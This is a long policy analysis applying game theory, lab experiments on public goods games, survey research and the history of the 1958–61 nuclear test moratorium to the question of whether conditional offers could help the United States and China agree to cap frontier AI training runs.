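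Another solution is to hand the promises to a mediator. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) analyses a game in which each member of a group can tell a mediator that it will contribute if all the others send the same message. If everyone sends it, the mediator carries out all the contributions at once. If anyone does not, those who sent it contribute nothing. A member that holds back therefore cannot take advantage of the others, and no subgroup can leave in a way that benefits all of its members. A treaty's ratification clause works in much the same way until the treaty takes effect. But the mediator also makes the contributions on the players' behalf, and no international body could cap American or Chinese training runs if the two governments refused.

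### What the theory assumes, and what fails for AI

The models require promises to be binding. Molina and colleagues rely on the international-law rule that parties must perform treaties in good faith. They note that some countries have refused legally binding climate targets, which suggests that countries take such obligations seriously. Guttman relies on repeated dealings, in which a party that breaks its word gains once but loses the benefit of being believed later. Legal duty gives AI commitments modest protection, because neither the United States nor China has to submit to an outside enforcer. Repetition may be a weaker safeguard than in climate policy, because a government that expects the next few AI systems to settle the contest has less reason to protect its reputation.

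Effort must also be visible. Guttman acknowledges that matching requires a lot of information, including what others contribute, the matching rates they have set and how much they value the public good. Large training runs need large data centres, so their rough scale is hard to hide completely, but what developers do inside those data centres is much harder to observe. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the folk theorem to players with private information by letting them disclose it conditionally. It includes cases where conditional disclosure makes an efficient outcome possible when unconditional disclosure does not. For example, a government might reveal test results only if its rival did the same.

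Even a government that could observe everything its rival did could not be sure how much the rival had held back, because restraint is the difference between what a country does and what it would have done. A government could announce an enormous training run it never intended to carry out, cancel it, and claim that its rival owed it a matching sacrifice. A cap at an absolute level would prevent that particular trick.

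A smaller problem is that a matching rate needs a unit. The amount of computation used in training would provide one, although the same cut might be a much bigger sacrifice for one country than for the other. Other kinds of restraint, such as keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, are closer to all or nothing. An offer to do one specific thing in return for another suits these better than a matching rate.

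The most clearly false assumption is that neither country cares how well the other does. In the example, A is equally content with a payoff of 2 whether B gets 1 or 3. The American and Chinese governments both care who is ahead, so even if restraint made them equally safer, a government that thought it had given up more of its position could still see it as a loss.

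## Does matching hold every country to the least ambitious one?

Matching doesn't have to hold every country to the level of the least ambitious one, but that country limits how much an agreement can require. It may accept much more than it would do alone, because whatever it accepts also binds its rivals. Whether it does so depends on how unequal the countries are and on what the more ambitious ones would do if the talks failed.

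### Underdal's law

Underdal set out the law of the least ambitious program in a 1980 book on managing fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. He argued that when states can manage a problem only through an agreement among all the significant parties, and they judge each measure purely on its merits, they will agree only to measures that the least enthusiastic party accepts.

*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) traces this conclusion to three assumptions. First, an international decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to. Second, states are rational and choose their bargaining positions by the consequences they expect. Third, each state cares only about its own payoff, not about what others gain. Underdal treated these as useful simplifications and accepted that arguments, payments or political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant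 state. But a state that prefers no agreement only has to withhold its consent, so the states that want one have to do the persuading.

In 1998 Underdal narrowed the law by adding that only pivotal parties have a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz cite the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect even though the United States, then the world's largest emitter, had repudiated it. A treaty can therefore enter into force without a country whose participation is needed to solve the problem.

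The law limits what countries will agree to do together, but it does not imply that a more ambitious country must cut back what it does alone. That country falls to its rival's level only if it has made its own restraint depend on the rival's.

### When the reluctant party does not get its way

Hovi and Sprinz give four reasons why the law applies less widely than people often assume. One is that some international bodies take votes; the International Whaling Commission, for example, can amend its main rules by a three-quarters majority. Still, states tend to seek everyone's consent even where they could vote. In a database of environmental regimes, treaties formally required unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but states used one or the other in 79%. The voting argument also doesn't apply to an agreement between two countries, since neither can outvote the other.

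Underdal also assumed that if talks fail, each state goes back to deciding for itself. But often an existing arrangement continues instead, which can shift the veto from the arrangement's sceptics to its supporters. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, any of those members could block their removal.

Unanimity protects the status quo, which is not always the least ambitious option. At the EU's treaty negotiations of 1996–97, the United Kingdom proposed limits on the powers of the European Court of Justice. The proposal was less ambitious than leaving those powers unchanged, and it failed because it needed the support of every government.

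The remaining objection is that the outcome can depend on which rule states vote on first. Suppose two states would both accept a strict rule or a mild one over no rule, but disagree about which is better. If they vote on the strict rule first, the state that prefers the mild one can safely reject it, because it knows the other will then accept the mild rule. If they vote on the mild rule first, the state that prefers the strict one can use the same tactic to get it.

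Hovi and Sprinz also describe a case in which the least ambitious party gave way even though the decision had to be unanimous. In the 1980s, members of what is now the EU negotiated the Large Combustion Plant Directive to limit air pollution from power stations and other large plants. The United Kingdom was the least ambitious. Other governments compensated its former allies until it stood alone, and it eventually made concessions. The case suggests that a veto is harder for a country to use alone, which is consistent with Underdal, who allowed for payments and pressure. The tactic would work poorly in talks between the United States and China, because neither side has allies at the table for the other to win over.

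### The minimum rule

A better reply to Underdal is that the minimum rule changes how much restraint the reluctant party wants to propose. Under this rule, each party proposes a level of restraint and the lowest proposal binds everyone. Although this looks like the law of the least ambitious program written into a treaty, it means that a party's proposal affects its rivals' restraint as well as its own.

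In the matching game, each of the two equal countries stops at 1 unit if it acts alone. If a pact instead binds both to a common level m, A's payoff (total restraint minus half the square of its own) is 2m − ½m². Each one-unit rise in m gives A two more units of total restraint, so A wants m to rise until the burden of its own restraint grows just as fast, which happens at m = 2. B wants the same level, and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1.5. Full matching gives the same result, but under the pact neither country has to announce a matching rate.

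Neither country gains by proposing less than 2. If B proposes less than 2, A cannot raise the common level and could only hurt itself by going lower still. If B proposes 2 or more, A can set the common level at 2, which is its best choice. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) proves this for any number of equal parties, provided all of them take part. In the example, each of n equal countries would propose n times what it would do alone.

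A high proposal is also safe. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) point out in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* that no party has to do more than it proposed, so others cannot exploit it. Their experiment gives this reasoning some support, since a uniform minimum worked better than individual pledges.

The rule doesn't guarantee a good result, however. If A and B both propose 1.2, neither can raise the level by itself, so they may stay there. But A loses nothing by proposing 2 in the next round and waiting for B to follow.

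With many countries, a more serious problem is that some will prefer to stay outside. In Dannenberg and colleagues' model, only three equal countries would form a group that did what was best for its members. In a group of four, each member would do 4 units. A member could raise its payoff by 1.5 by leaving, since it would then do only 1 unit while the others did 3 each. Two equal countries don't face this temptation, because the group ends as soon as either leaves, and both countries' payoffs drop from 2 to 1.5. In this respect, a pact between the United States and China would be easier to sustain than a climate agreement.

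### When one country wants restraint less

Dannenberg and colleagues caution that differences in wealth, costs and benefits may make it harder to agree on a uniform minimum. Suppose costs are the same as before and A still values each unit of total restraint at 1, but B values it at only 0.5, perhaps because B's government thinks a serious accident is less likely.

| Situation | A's restraint | B's restraint | A's payoff | B's payoff |
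|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Pact at B's preferred common level | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| No pact, and A does nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| No pact, and A does 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.475 |
| Pact at the level with the largest combined payoff | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 0.375 |

If a pact has to set one level for both countries, B's preferred level is 1, twice what it would do alone, but B would rather have no pact. A is already doing 1, so the pact would bring no extra restraint from A and would only oblige B to do another half unit. B gains 0.25 from that half unit and loses 0.375 by doing it. If the pact set only a floor, which A could exceed, B might sign and propose 0.5. A would still do 1 for its own reasons, so neither country's level would change.

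The minimum rule therefore works best between countries that want restraint about equally. In this example, B joins willingly if it values restraint at more than two thirds of A's rate. Below that, B prefers to leave the restraint to A. At exactly two thirds, the common level of restraint would be about 1.33, more than either country would choose alone.

A could change B's mind by threatening to exercise no restraint unless B accepts the pact. If B believed the threat, it would expect 0.125 from refusing and 0.5 from accepting, so it would accept. But carrying out the threat would leave A with 0.5, when it could get 1.0 by returning to its preferred level of restraint. B therefore has good reason to think A is bluffing, unless A has bound itself to follow through.

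If A makes 1 unit of its pledge unconditional, B's refusal cannot hold both countries to the lowest level of restraint, and the total never falls below the 1.5 units they would undertake without a pact. But B then knows it can have A's restraint without giving anything in return, which weakens A's offer.

### The temptation to promise too little

A can get B to accept the pact without threatening to do nothing, because B will accept as long as A would otherwise do less than 0.75. Suppose A claims it would do 0.7 alone. B gets 0.475 by refusing and 0.5 by accepting, so it should accept. If B refuses anyway and A keeps to 0.7, A gets 0.955. By understating what it would do, A could gain 0.5 and risks losing only 0.045.

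This tempts A to understate what it would have done anyway, which B can hardly check. Some opponents of an unconditional 30% target for the EU reasoned similarly in 2010, arguing that the EU should keep something to offer in negotiations. If the understatement fails to produce a deal, both countries are worse off. In the example, total restraint falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and B's payoff falls by more than A's.

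Research on climate negotiations suggests that leverage is a real concern. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) showed that if a country commits itself to cuts before negotiating, total emissions can end up higher, because the commitment weakens its bargaining position. *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed later work, reports that unconditional action by one country typically has no effect, or even an adverse one, on how much others cut, while conditional action can help under some circumstances. Moving early also leaves less for a deal to add, and hard bargaining can easily destroy a small remaining gain when neither side knows the other's costs.

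The United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer without requiring other countries to do the same, and still reached an agreement with them later. In April 1979, it banned most aerosols containing these chemicals, called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter estimated that the ban had reduced the American share of world emissions from about 50% to roughly 20%. They warned that it had offered other countries a free ride and might have seriously eroded American leverage. Yet in 1987 the United States and the other main producers agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required deep cuts in CFCs. Even if the ban had weakened American leverage, the United States had other ways to put pressure on reluctant countries, including the treaty's restrictions on trade with those that stayed out.

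A government can also lose goodwill if the unconditional part of its pledge is low. Aklin and colleagues ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges increased public support for ambitious climate policy abroad. Countries that wanted money or technology won foreign support for it only if they combined their conditional pledges with ambitious unconditional ones. How much this matters for AI depends on how far public opinion constrains a government's security policy, which may well differ between the United States and China.

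### Ways to move a reluctant country

A could pay B to join. The pact at 1 unit each raises A's payoff by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.125, so any payment between 0.125 and 0.5 leaves both better off. With a larger payment, they could go beyond B's preferred level to 1.5 each, which gives the largest combined payoff. A would have to pay at least 0.25 and could pay up to 0.875 without ending up worse off. Since A doesn't need a threat, it can keep its unconditional part at 1.

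Compensating B gives it a reason to exaggerate its reluctance so that it gets more. If B is a rival, the compensation may also strengthen it. The United States could offer China easier access to advanced chips in return for a cap on training runs, but China would need those chips to race if the cap broke down.

Another approach is to leave the most reluctant countries out at first. Schmidt and Ockenfels note that if all 192 countries had to accept the lowest proposal, the least willing would block any progress. They suggest starting with a club of major economies and bringing in others later through border taxes and financial support.

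Hovi and colleagues simulated such a club. Enthusiastic countries start it, and every member must spend at least 1% of its national income on cutting emissions. Members trade with one another on better terms and can promise to cut more each time another country joins. Under some conditions, the United States or the EU could start a lasting club alone, but China could not. The extra promises and the trade benefits worked best together. The simulation treats all promises as fully credible, which is optimistic. Hovi and colleagues also cite a review of 17 real climate clubs, which found that they were little more than forums for discussion.

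A club can also attract more members by asking less of them. Dannenberg and colleagues put students into groups of ten and let each student choose whether to join a coalition, where the lowest proposal from any member became the minimum for all members. About five students joined on average, compared with 3.5 when the rules required members to do what was jointly best for them. But the larger the coalition was, the further its members fell short of what was jointly best.

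A country could also adopt a floor that it cannot later lower. The floor would remain after a failed negotiation, much as the Iraq sanctions stayed in place until the Security Council agreed to lift them. But countries can foresee this and start low. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, tested a rule like the Paris Agreement's, under which no player could contribute less than in the previous period. They measured cooperation on a scale from 0%, the purely selfish level, to 100%, the level best for the group. In the first of five periods, groups under this rule cooperated 33.7 percentage points less than groups that could choose freely each time. Their later gains did not make up for this early loss.

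Alt and colleagues then let players propose a common minimum for the first period, with the lowest proposal binding everyone. Average cooperation rose from 24.5% to 49.3%, higher than in groups that had no rule. When the minimum was only a recommendation, cooperation did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Players gradually stopped contributing more than the recommended minimum once they saw others contribute less. A minimum therefore seems to work best when rivals set its starting level together and cannot ignore it. Two governments with no outside enforcer would find it hard to make the minimum binding.

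### Who could hold back an AI agreement?

Underdal's law applies almost unchanged to a cap on frontier AI training. Neither the United States nor China can outvote the other, and they have no earlier cap to fall back on if talks fail. Leaving out the reluctant country would not help either, because a cap needs both countries.

Other measures would give a veto to different countries. Controls on chip supply would also depend on Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and on the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A promise between the United States and China to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons would be useful even if no other nuclear-armed state joined. The drafters of an agreement therefore have some control over who can block it, and they need not require the consent of countries whose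 participation would add little.

The least enthusiastic party may also be a group inside one of the two countries. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so 34 senators can block one the president has signed. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* finds that domestic politics tends to give extra weight to powerful groups that stand to lose from stricter climate policy. AI developers and chip makers would be in a similar position. A rival's offer to match could help a president answer their complaint that a cap would give China the lead, but it would not compensate them for lost sales.

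If talks on a cap failed, each country would fall back on its own laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion. Neither depends on what a rival does, so both would remain in force.

The two governments also lose little leverage over a cap by having these laws, because neither law limits the size of training runs. In the numerical example, A gave B the same restraint it was trying to trade and got nothing in return. The United States and China could avoid this by requiring tests and incident reports unconditionally and making only the cap depend on what the other country does.

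The greater danger to domestic laws would come after the talks. Congress can override a state's law, and Chinese regulators can rewrite their rules without a public vote. If either government concluded that its rival had refused all restraint, it might see its own safety rules as a handicap.

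## What have experiments found about conditional offers?

In laboratory experiments, people contribute much more when enforced rules tie each person's contribution to everyone else's. In surveys, however, people do not, on average, want their own government to do more when a foreign government announces that it will do more if others do. The results differ partly because experimenters can guarantee that a promise takes effect, while a government can only say that it will.

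### Conditional cooperators

Most laboratory experiments use a public goods game. In a common version, four people each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group gains 0.6 overall. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A purely selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

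In 2001, the economists Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr used this game to measure how many people contribute more when others do. Their 44 students in Zurich each chose an unconditional contribution, then filled in a table with what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. One randomly chosen member of each group had to contribute according to their table, so any entry could cost real money. About half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Roughly 30% gave nothing, whatever the others gave.

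On average, the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the contributions they were responding to. This shortfall, together with the free riders, helps explain why contributions usually fall when people play the game repeatedly. Players who start out generous see others giving less and cut back.

Smaller steps can help with this. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) put 368 students into groups of four for five rounds. In each round, some groups made one contribution decision and others made five, with the same total to spend. Average contributions were 31.5 out of 100 with one decision and 59.5 with five. A player who gives a little at a time can see whether the others follow before risking more. As in Alt and colleagues' experiment, forbidding players to give less than in the previous round made them start cautiously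 and did not raise cooperation.

Two governments could apply the same idea by tightening a cap on training runs in small steps, each taking the next step only if the other had taken the last one.

### Offers that the rules carry out

Gürdal and colleagues tested their mediator on 96 students in Istanbul. A computer acted as the mediator and carried out an agreement only if the whole group consented. The students played ten periods in fixed groups of four, and each decided whether to consent and how much to contribute if the agreement failed. The agreement required each member to contribute all 20 tokens in half the groups and 10 tokens in the other half.

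About 80% of students consented at the start in both versions. When the agreement required all 20 tokens, 10 of the 12 groups reached it in more than half of the periods, and average contributions were at least 75% of the maximum from the third period on. When it required only 10 tokens, 5 of the 12 groups reached it that often, and average contributions stayed below 50%. Students also learned to make the safest choice, which is to consent but offer nothing if the agreement fails. About a fifth or fewer did so in the first period, but more than half did by the last.

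The weaker agreement did badly partly because some of the more generous students refused it. They offered more than 10 tokens on their own, apparently to show that the group could do better, but gave up when too few others followed. A conditional offer that asks for too little may therefore put off the people who most want restraint. Gürdal and colleagues compared a strong conditional agreement with a weak one but had no groups that played without the mediator, so their experiment can't show how much difference the mediator made.

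Schmidt and Ockenfels compared conditional and unconditional promises, using 500 participants in Munich. They played in groups of four, and in the main experiment they had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from a shared pot. Before contributing, those who chose to take part could negotiate for three minutes under one of three rules. Under individual pledges, each player promised an amount of their own. Under a tailored agreement, the players had to agree unanimously on each player's amount. Under the minimum rule, the lowest proposal bound everyone.

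The table gives average promises and contributions as percentages of the level that was best for the group.

| Rule | Contributed, binding promises | Promised, non-binding | Contributed, non-binding promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| Tailored agreement | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Minimum rule | 83% | 78% | 52% |

The minimum rule did best whether or not promises were binding. Even when players were free to break their promises, they contributed slightly more under it than other groups did under binding individual pledges. Enforcement raised contributions by 31 percentage points under the minimum rule but only 11 under individual pledges, which were too low for enforcement to add much.

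Tailored agreements failed mainly because the players couldn't settle on one. Only 43% of those negotiations succeeded, but those that did committed players to 87% of the best level. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players identical, tailored agreements did about as well as the minimum rule (58% and 57%), while individual pledges reached 41%. A single number seems to help unequal parties because it gives them something obvious to agree on. The United States and China might find it easier to agree on one limit for both than on a list of different concessions.

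The experiment's setup favored the minimum rule in one respect. As long as at least three players joined, every member gained from a higher minimum, up to the level that was best for the group, so no player was in the position of a government that would rather have no pact than a strict one.

### A veto over everyone's pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, a country can see all the pledges before deciding whether to take part. The economist Bård Harstad modelled this as bargaining with a veto. In his model, each party proposes its own contribution, then all vote on the complete set. If any party rejects it, they all start again, and the delay leaves them worse off.

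If the parties know exactly how much each of them loses from delay, the veto does little to raise pledges. Suppose they all expect a generous set of pledges. Any party can cut its own pledge slightly, because the others would rather accept a slightly worse deal now than wait for the better one. The same reasoning applies to the reduced pledges, and so on until nobody offers more than it would have anyway. Uncertainty can stop this, because if one of the others may be unusually patient, cutting a pledge increases the risk that it will reject the whole deal.

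Harstad's model predicts that each country will pledge less than it would under a jointly negotiated treaty, but that more countries will join. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of such a treaty, maximises the product of all the parties' gains. Pledges are smaller in Harstad's model because each party's pledge maximises a similar product that gives less weight to the other parties' gains.

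Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version of pledge-and-review on 310 people in Auckland. Participants played 20 rounds in pairs, changing partners after each round. Each player had 12 units to keep or contribute, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to both players. In the basic game, contributions took effect at once. In the other versions, players made pledges that took effect only if both approved. If either refused, each received a fallback payment, either fixed at 12 or drawn at random as 6 or 18. When it was random, some players learned the amounts before pledging and others only afterwards.

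| Version | Average pledge | Pairs that agreed | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | – | – | 2.6 |
| Veto, fixed fallback | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Veto, random fallback known before pledging | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Veto, random fallback revealed after pledging | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 |

Players pledged and contributed the most when the fallback was fixed, and their cooperation in that version did not decline over the 20 rounds. The theory had predicted that self-interested players would pledge only 0 to 2 with a fixed fallback, but the full 12 when they pledged without knowing their fallback. In all three versions, the veto raised average earnings by about 10%.

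Lippert and Tremewan argue that a veto lets conditional cooperators be generous without risk. Suppose each player gets 12 if either refuses the deal, and one pledges 12 while the other pledges 6. If both approve, the generous player gets 13.5 and the other gets 19.5. If the generous player refuses, they lose only 1.5 while the other loses 7.5, so a low pledge is risky. In about 6% of votes, a player gave up earnings to punish a partner in this way. Even a small chance of losing the whole deal can be enough to discourage low pledges.

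Uncertainty about what players would earn without a deal weakened the threat to reject one. A player whose fallback payoff turned out to be 6 always earned more by approving, however little the partner had pledged. Some players with a fallback of 18 also approved deals that cost them money and helped the partner. A government that badly needed an AI agreement would have the same difficulty, since its rival could pledge little and still expect its approval.

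### Review without a veto

The Paris Agreement's formal review of progress is weaker than this veto. Other countries can criticise what a government has done, but they cannot vote to cancel the deal. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, studied this kind of review with 195 students in Magdeburg.

The students played in groups of five. Each had 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and every chip that anyone contributed paid each member €0.05. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer out of 100, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100. Each group first chose a collective target, then its members made individual pledges and contributed chips in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another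 on the German school scale, either after pledging, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

Grading affected the students' proposals and pledges more than their contributions. The average proposed target was about 79 chips without grading and about 92 with grading after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose. Contributions rose most with grading at the end, by 19%, but even this increase was not quite statistically significant. In every version, average contributions were lower than average pledges, which were lower than the targets.

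Free riders greatly reduced what their groups contributed. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of these had a member who gave five or fewer in the first stage. The six worst groups averaged between one and two such members. Conditional cooperators saw these low contributions and gave less in the second stage.

Players in Auckland could cancel a bad set of pledges, while those in Magdeburg could only show disapproval, and that probably explains much of the difference in results. A dialogue in which American and Chinese officials report on their AI safety work would resemble the Magdeburg game, and could easily produce more ambitious statements without much more restraint.

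### What voters make of foreign pledges

A public conditional pledge might also work by persuading voters abroad to demand more from their own government. Aklin and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 people in October 2021, the week before the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Respondents read that countries needed to cut emissions by 30% on average by 2030, then said how large a cut their own country should promise. Later they read about another country's pledge and answered again.

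Aklin and colleagues based that pledge on each person's first answer. If someone had said 40%, the other country might promise 30%, 40% or 50% unconditionally, or it might promise 30% or 40% plus another 10 percentage points "if other countries agree to the same".

Only the other country's unconditional promise of a 50% cut made such a person want a bigger cut at home, and the effect was small. Respondents wanted a smaller cut from their own government when the other country promised 30% plus a conditional 10 points than when it promised 40% unconditionally. Whether they thought the other country resembled their own made no difference. These results cover nine of the ten countries because a coding error spoiled the German part of this experiment.

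People had more sympathy for conditions in their own country's pledge. In another of the experiments, respondents chose between possible pledges for their own country. For pledges up to 30%, the level respondents had read was necessary, the public in most countries preferred unconditional promises. For larger pledges, they tended to prefer that the last 10 points depend on what other countries did. Aklin and colleagues suggest that people want to do their share but not to make up for countries that don't. A government might therefore use a conditional pledge to reassure its own voters, even if the pledge does little to persuade foreign ones.

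Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, also found little public demand for reciprocity. They analysed a World Bank poll of 16 countries in which 86% of respondents wanted their country to act on climate change whether or not other countries reached an agreement. The figure was 96% in China and 73% in the United States. Just 8% overall wanted to act only if others did.

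Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average was 53 if other countries made no change, 64 if they cut a little and above 70 if they cut a lot. It did not fall if other countries burned more. Few people wanted to retaliate, and about as many wanted to make up the difference. The sample leaned Democratic, but the pattern also held among Republicans.

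Foreign emissions cuts influenced Americans in Tingley and Tomz's survey, while conditional foreign pledges had little effect in Aklin and colleagues' experiment. Tingley and Tomz described cuts by most of the world, whereas Aklin and colleagues described a promise by one country. People may well respond more to what others do than to what they offer. Governments seem to behave similarly. Aklin and colleagues cite research by Rowan (2022) in which countries made more ambitious Paris pledges after their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not after those partners made more ambitious pledges.

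If voters will not support burning more coal because another country does, a government's threat to abandon restraint when its rivals do is hard to believe. Tingley and Tomz found more support for punishing polluting countries in other ways, such as economic sanctions, especially when those countries were breaking a treaty.

These findings may not carry over to AI. Even on climate change, the other surveys that Aklin and colleagues review had mixed results on how much people care what other countries do. One, by Stroik and colleagues (2019), found conditional cooperators among the American public but virtually none among Chinese respondents. A country that limits its AI alone might also expect its rival to gain a military advantage, which it would not expect from cutting emissions alone. An American who supports climate action regardless of China could therefore consistently oppose a cap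 on American AI unless China adopts one too.

### Why do mechanisms succeed where announcements fail?

Credibility is part of the explanation. The students in Gürdal and colleagues' experiment knew that the computer would collect every contribution once all four had consented. A voter who reads about a foreign government's offer has no such assurance, and may take the condition as a sign that the government isn't keen to act. But credibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the minimum rule still outperformed individual pledges in Munich when promises weren't binding.

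It also matters who can satisfy the condition. A student in Istanbul could often complete the agreement by consenting. The respondents in Aklin and colleagues' experiment had no reason to think their own country could trigger the extra 10 points, because the offer depended on "other countries" in general. An American offer to China alone would be closer to the laboratory game, because China could trigger it by itself.

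The laboratory players had a selfish reason to contribute nothing, so a conditional offer could change their behaviour a lot. It could change survey respondents' views less, because most already wanted their country to act on climate change whatever others did. A government that refuses to cap its AI training runs unilaterally is more like the laboratory players, so the survey results may understate what a credible offer could achieve.

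### Can students stand in for governments?

Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that a different style of negotiation would not automatically produce more cooperation in the real world. Average earnings in Munich were about €20 for a 90-minute session. The students in the experiments knew what everyone stood to gain and could see exactly what everyone had contributed. But Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries express their climate pledges in different units, which makes it hard to tell who is making the greater sacrifice.

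Cooperation is in some ways harder in the laboratory than between governments. Players in Munich and Auckland were anonymous and changed partners after every round, so they had no reputation to protect, whereas the American and Chinese governments expect to deal with each other for decades. But the games also made cooperation easier in one way because, like the matching models, they did not reward anyone for finishing ahead of the others.

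Evidence on governments themselves is harder to interpret because nobody can randomly assign countries to different rules. *From Gridlock to Ratchet: Conditional Cooperation on Climate Change* examines how countries changed their targets under the Paris Agreement. It argues that trade competition can discourage climate action but may do so less when trading partners also commit. It also argues that political ties support conditional cooperation, especially when commitments are gradual, which agrees with Gallier and colleagues' finding that small steps help. But the United States and China compete a great deal and have few of these political ties.

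The laboratory results are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how much restraint a rule would produce. Students with full information and little at stake agreed on a tailored list less than half the time, so diplomats, who have less information and more to lose, are unlikely to find it easy.

The surveys are imperfect evidence about voters, and voters' opinions don't always determine policy. Aklin and colleagues recruited from commercial online panels, and their Indian sample included only English speakers. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, and American presidents often have more freedom in security policy than in energy policy. A conditional offer on AI could change a rival government's decision even if the rival's public ignored it.

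## Why did nuclear test moratoria that depended on the rival's restraint break down?

Nuclear powers have twice stopped testing for long periods on condition that their rivals did the same, in 1958–61 and 1985–87. Both moratoria collapsed, mainly because at least one side valued its own tests more than its rival's restraint. Secret preparations, tests by other countries and vague terms also weakened them, but similar promises survived the same problems after 1963 and after 1992.

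### The moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958, just after a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but that it might resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. The timing suited Moscow, because the United States was about to begin 35 tests, most of them in the Pacific. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The United States went ahead with its tests anyway, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September.

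In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of control posts could detect most tests. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a permanent ban (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The United States would stop testing for a year during the talks "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". It would then extend the halt one year at a time, provided inspections were working and talks on wider arms control were progressing.

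The talks were to open on 31 October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried to test before then. The United States carried out 37 tests in September and October. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, after the other two had stopped.

Under the terms of his offer, Eisenhower could have resumed testing at once. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), he said that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped testing as well. If the first Soviet test had automatically ended the American promise, the moratorium would have lasted less than a week.

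By August 1959, the three governments had made different promises. The United States extended its testing halt to the end of the year. Britain promised not to test while useful talks continued, and the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did.

The State Department's top-secret *Memorandum of Meeting* from December 1959 records senior American officials' discussion of what to do when their promise not to test expired. The director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, said there was "no evidence whatsoever" of Soviet underground tests. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, reported that an expert panel had found that the weapons then in development did not require immediate tests, though some safety questions were urgent. Vice President Richard Nixon thought public opinion would keep the president from ordering tests for at least 60 days unless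 the Soviets did something egregious. Another official, Gordon Gray, worried that the United States might never be able to resume testing and would end up with an "uncontrolled moratorium" without inspections.

The officials favoured extending the halt week by week without committing to it. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). He added that laboratory experiments would continue. Between January 1960 and August 1961, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out 35 experiments that released a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had never agreed on what counted as a test, and the US government chose not to count these experiments as weapons tests.

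France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. Soviet negotiators complained that an ally of the United States could keep testing while the Soviet Union could not.

The talks nearly succeeded in the spring of 1960. The negotiators agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. They still had to settle how long that moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and hopes of an agreement at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

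### The Soviet resumption

When John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing because they believed the moratorium was delaying new weapons, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy and his secretary of state had misgivings. On 8 August, the White House asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American test programme, for a standby plan to resume testing, according to the State Department's *List of Documents*.

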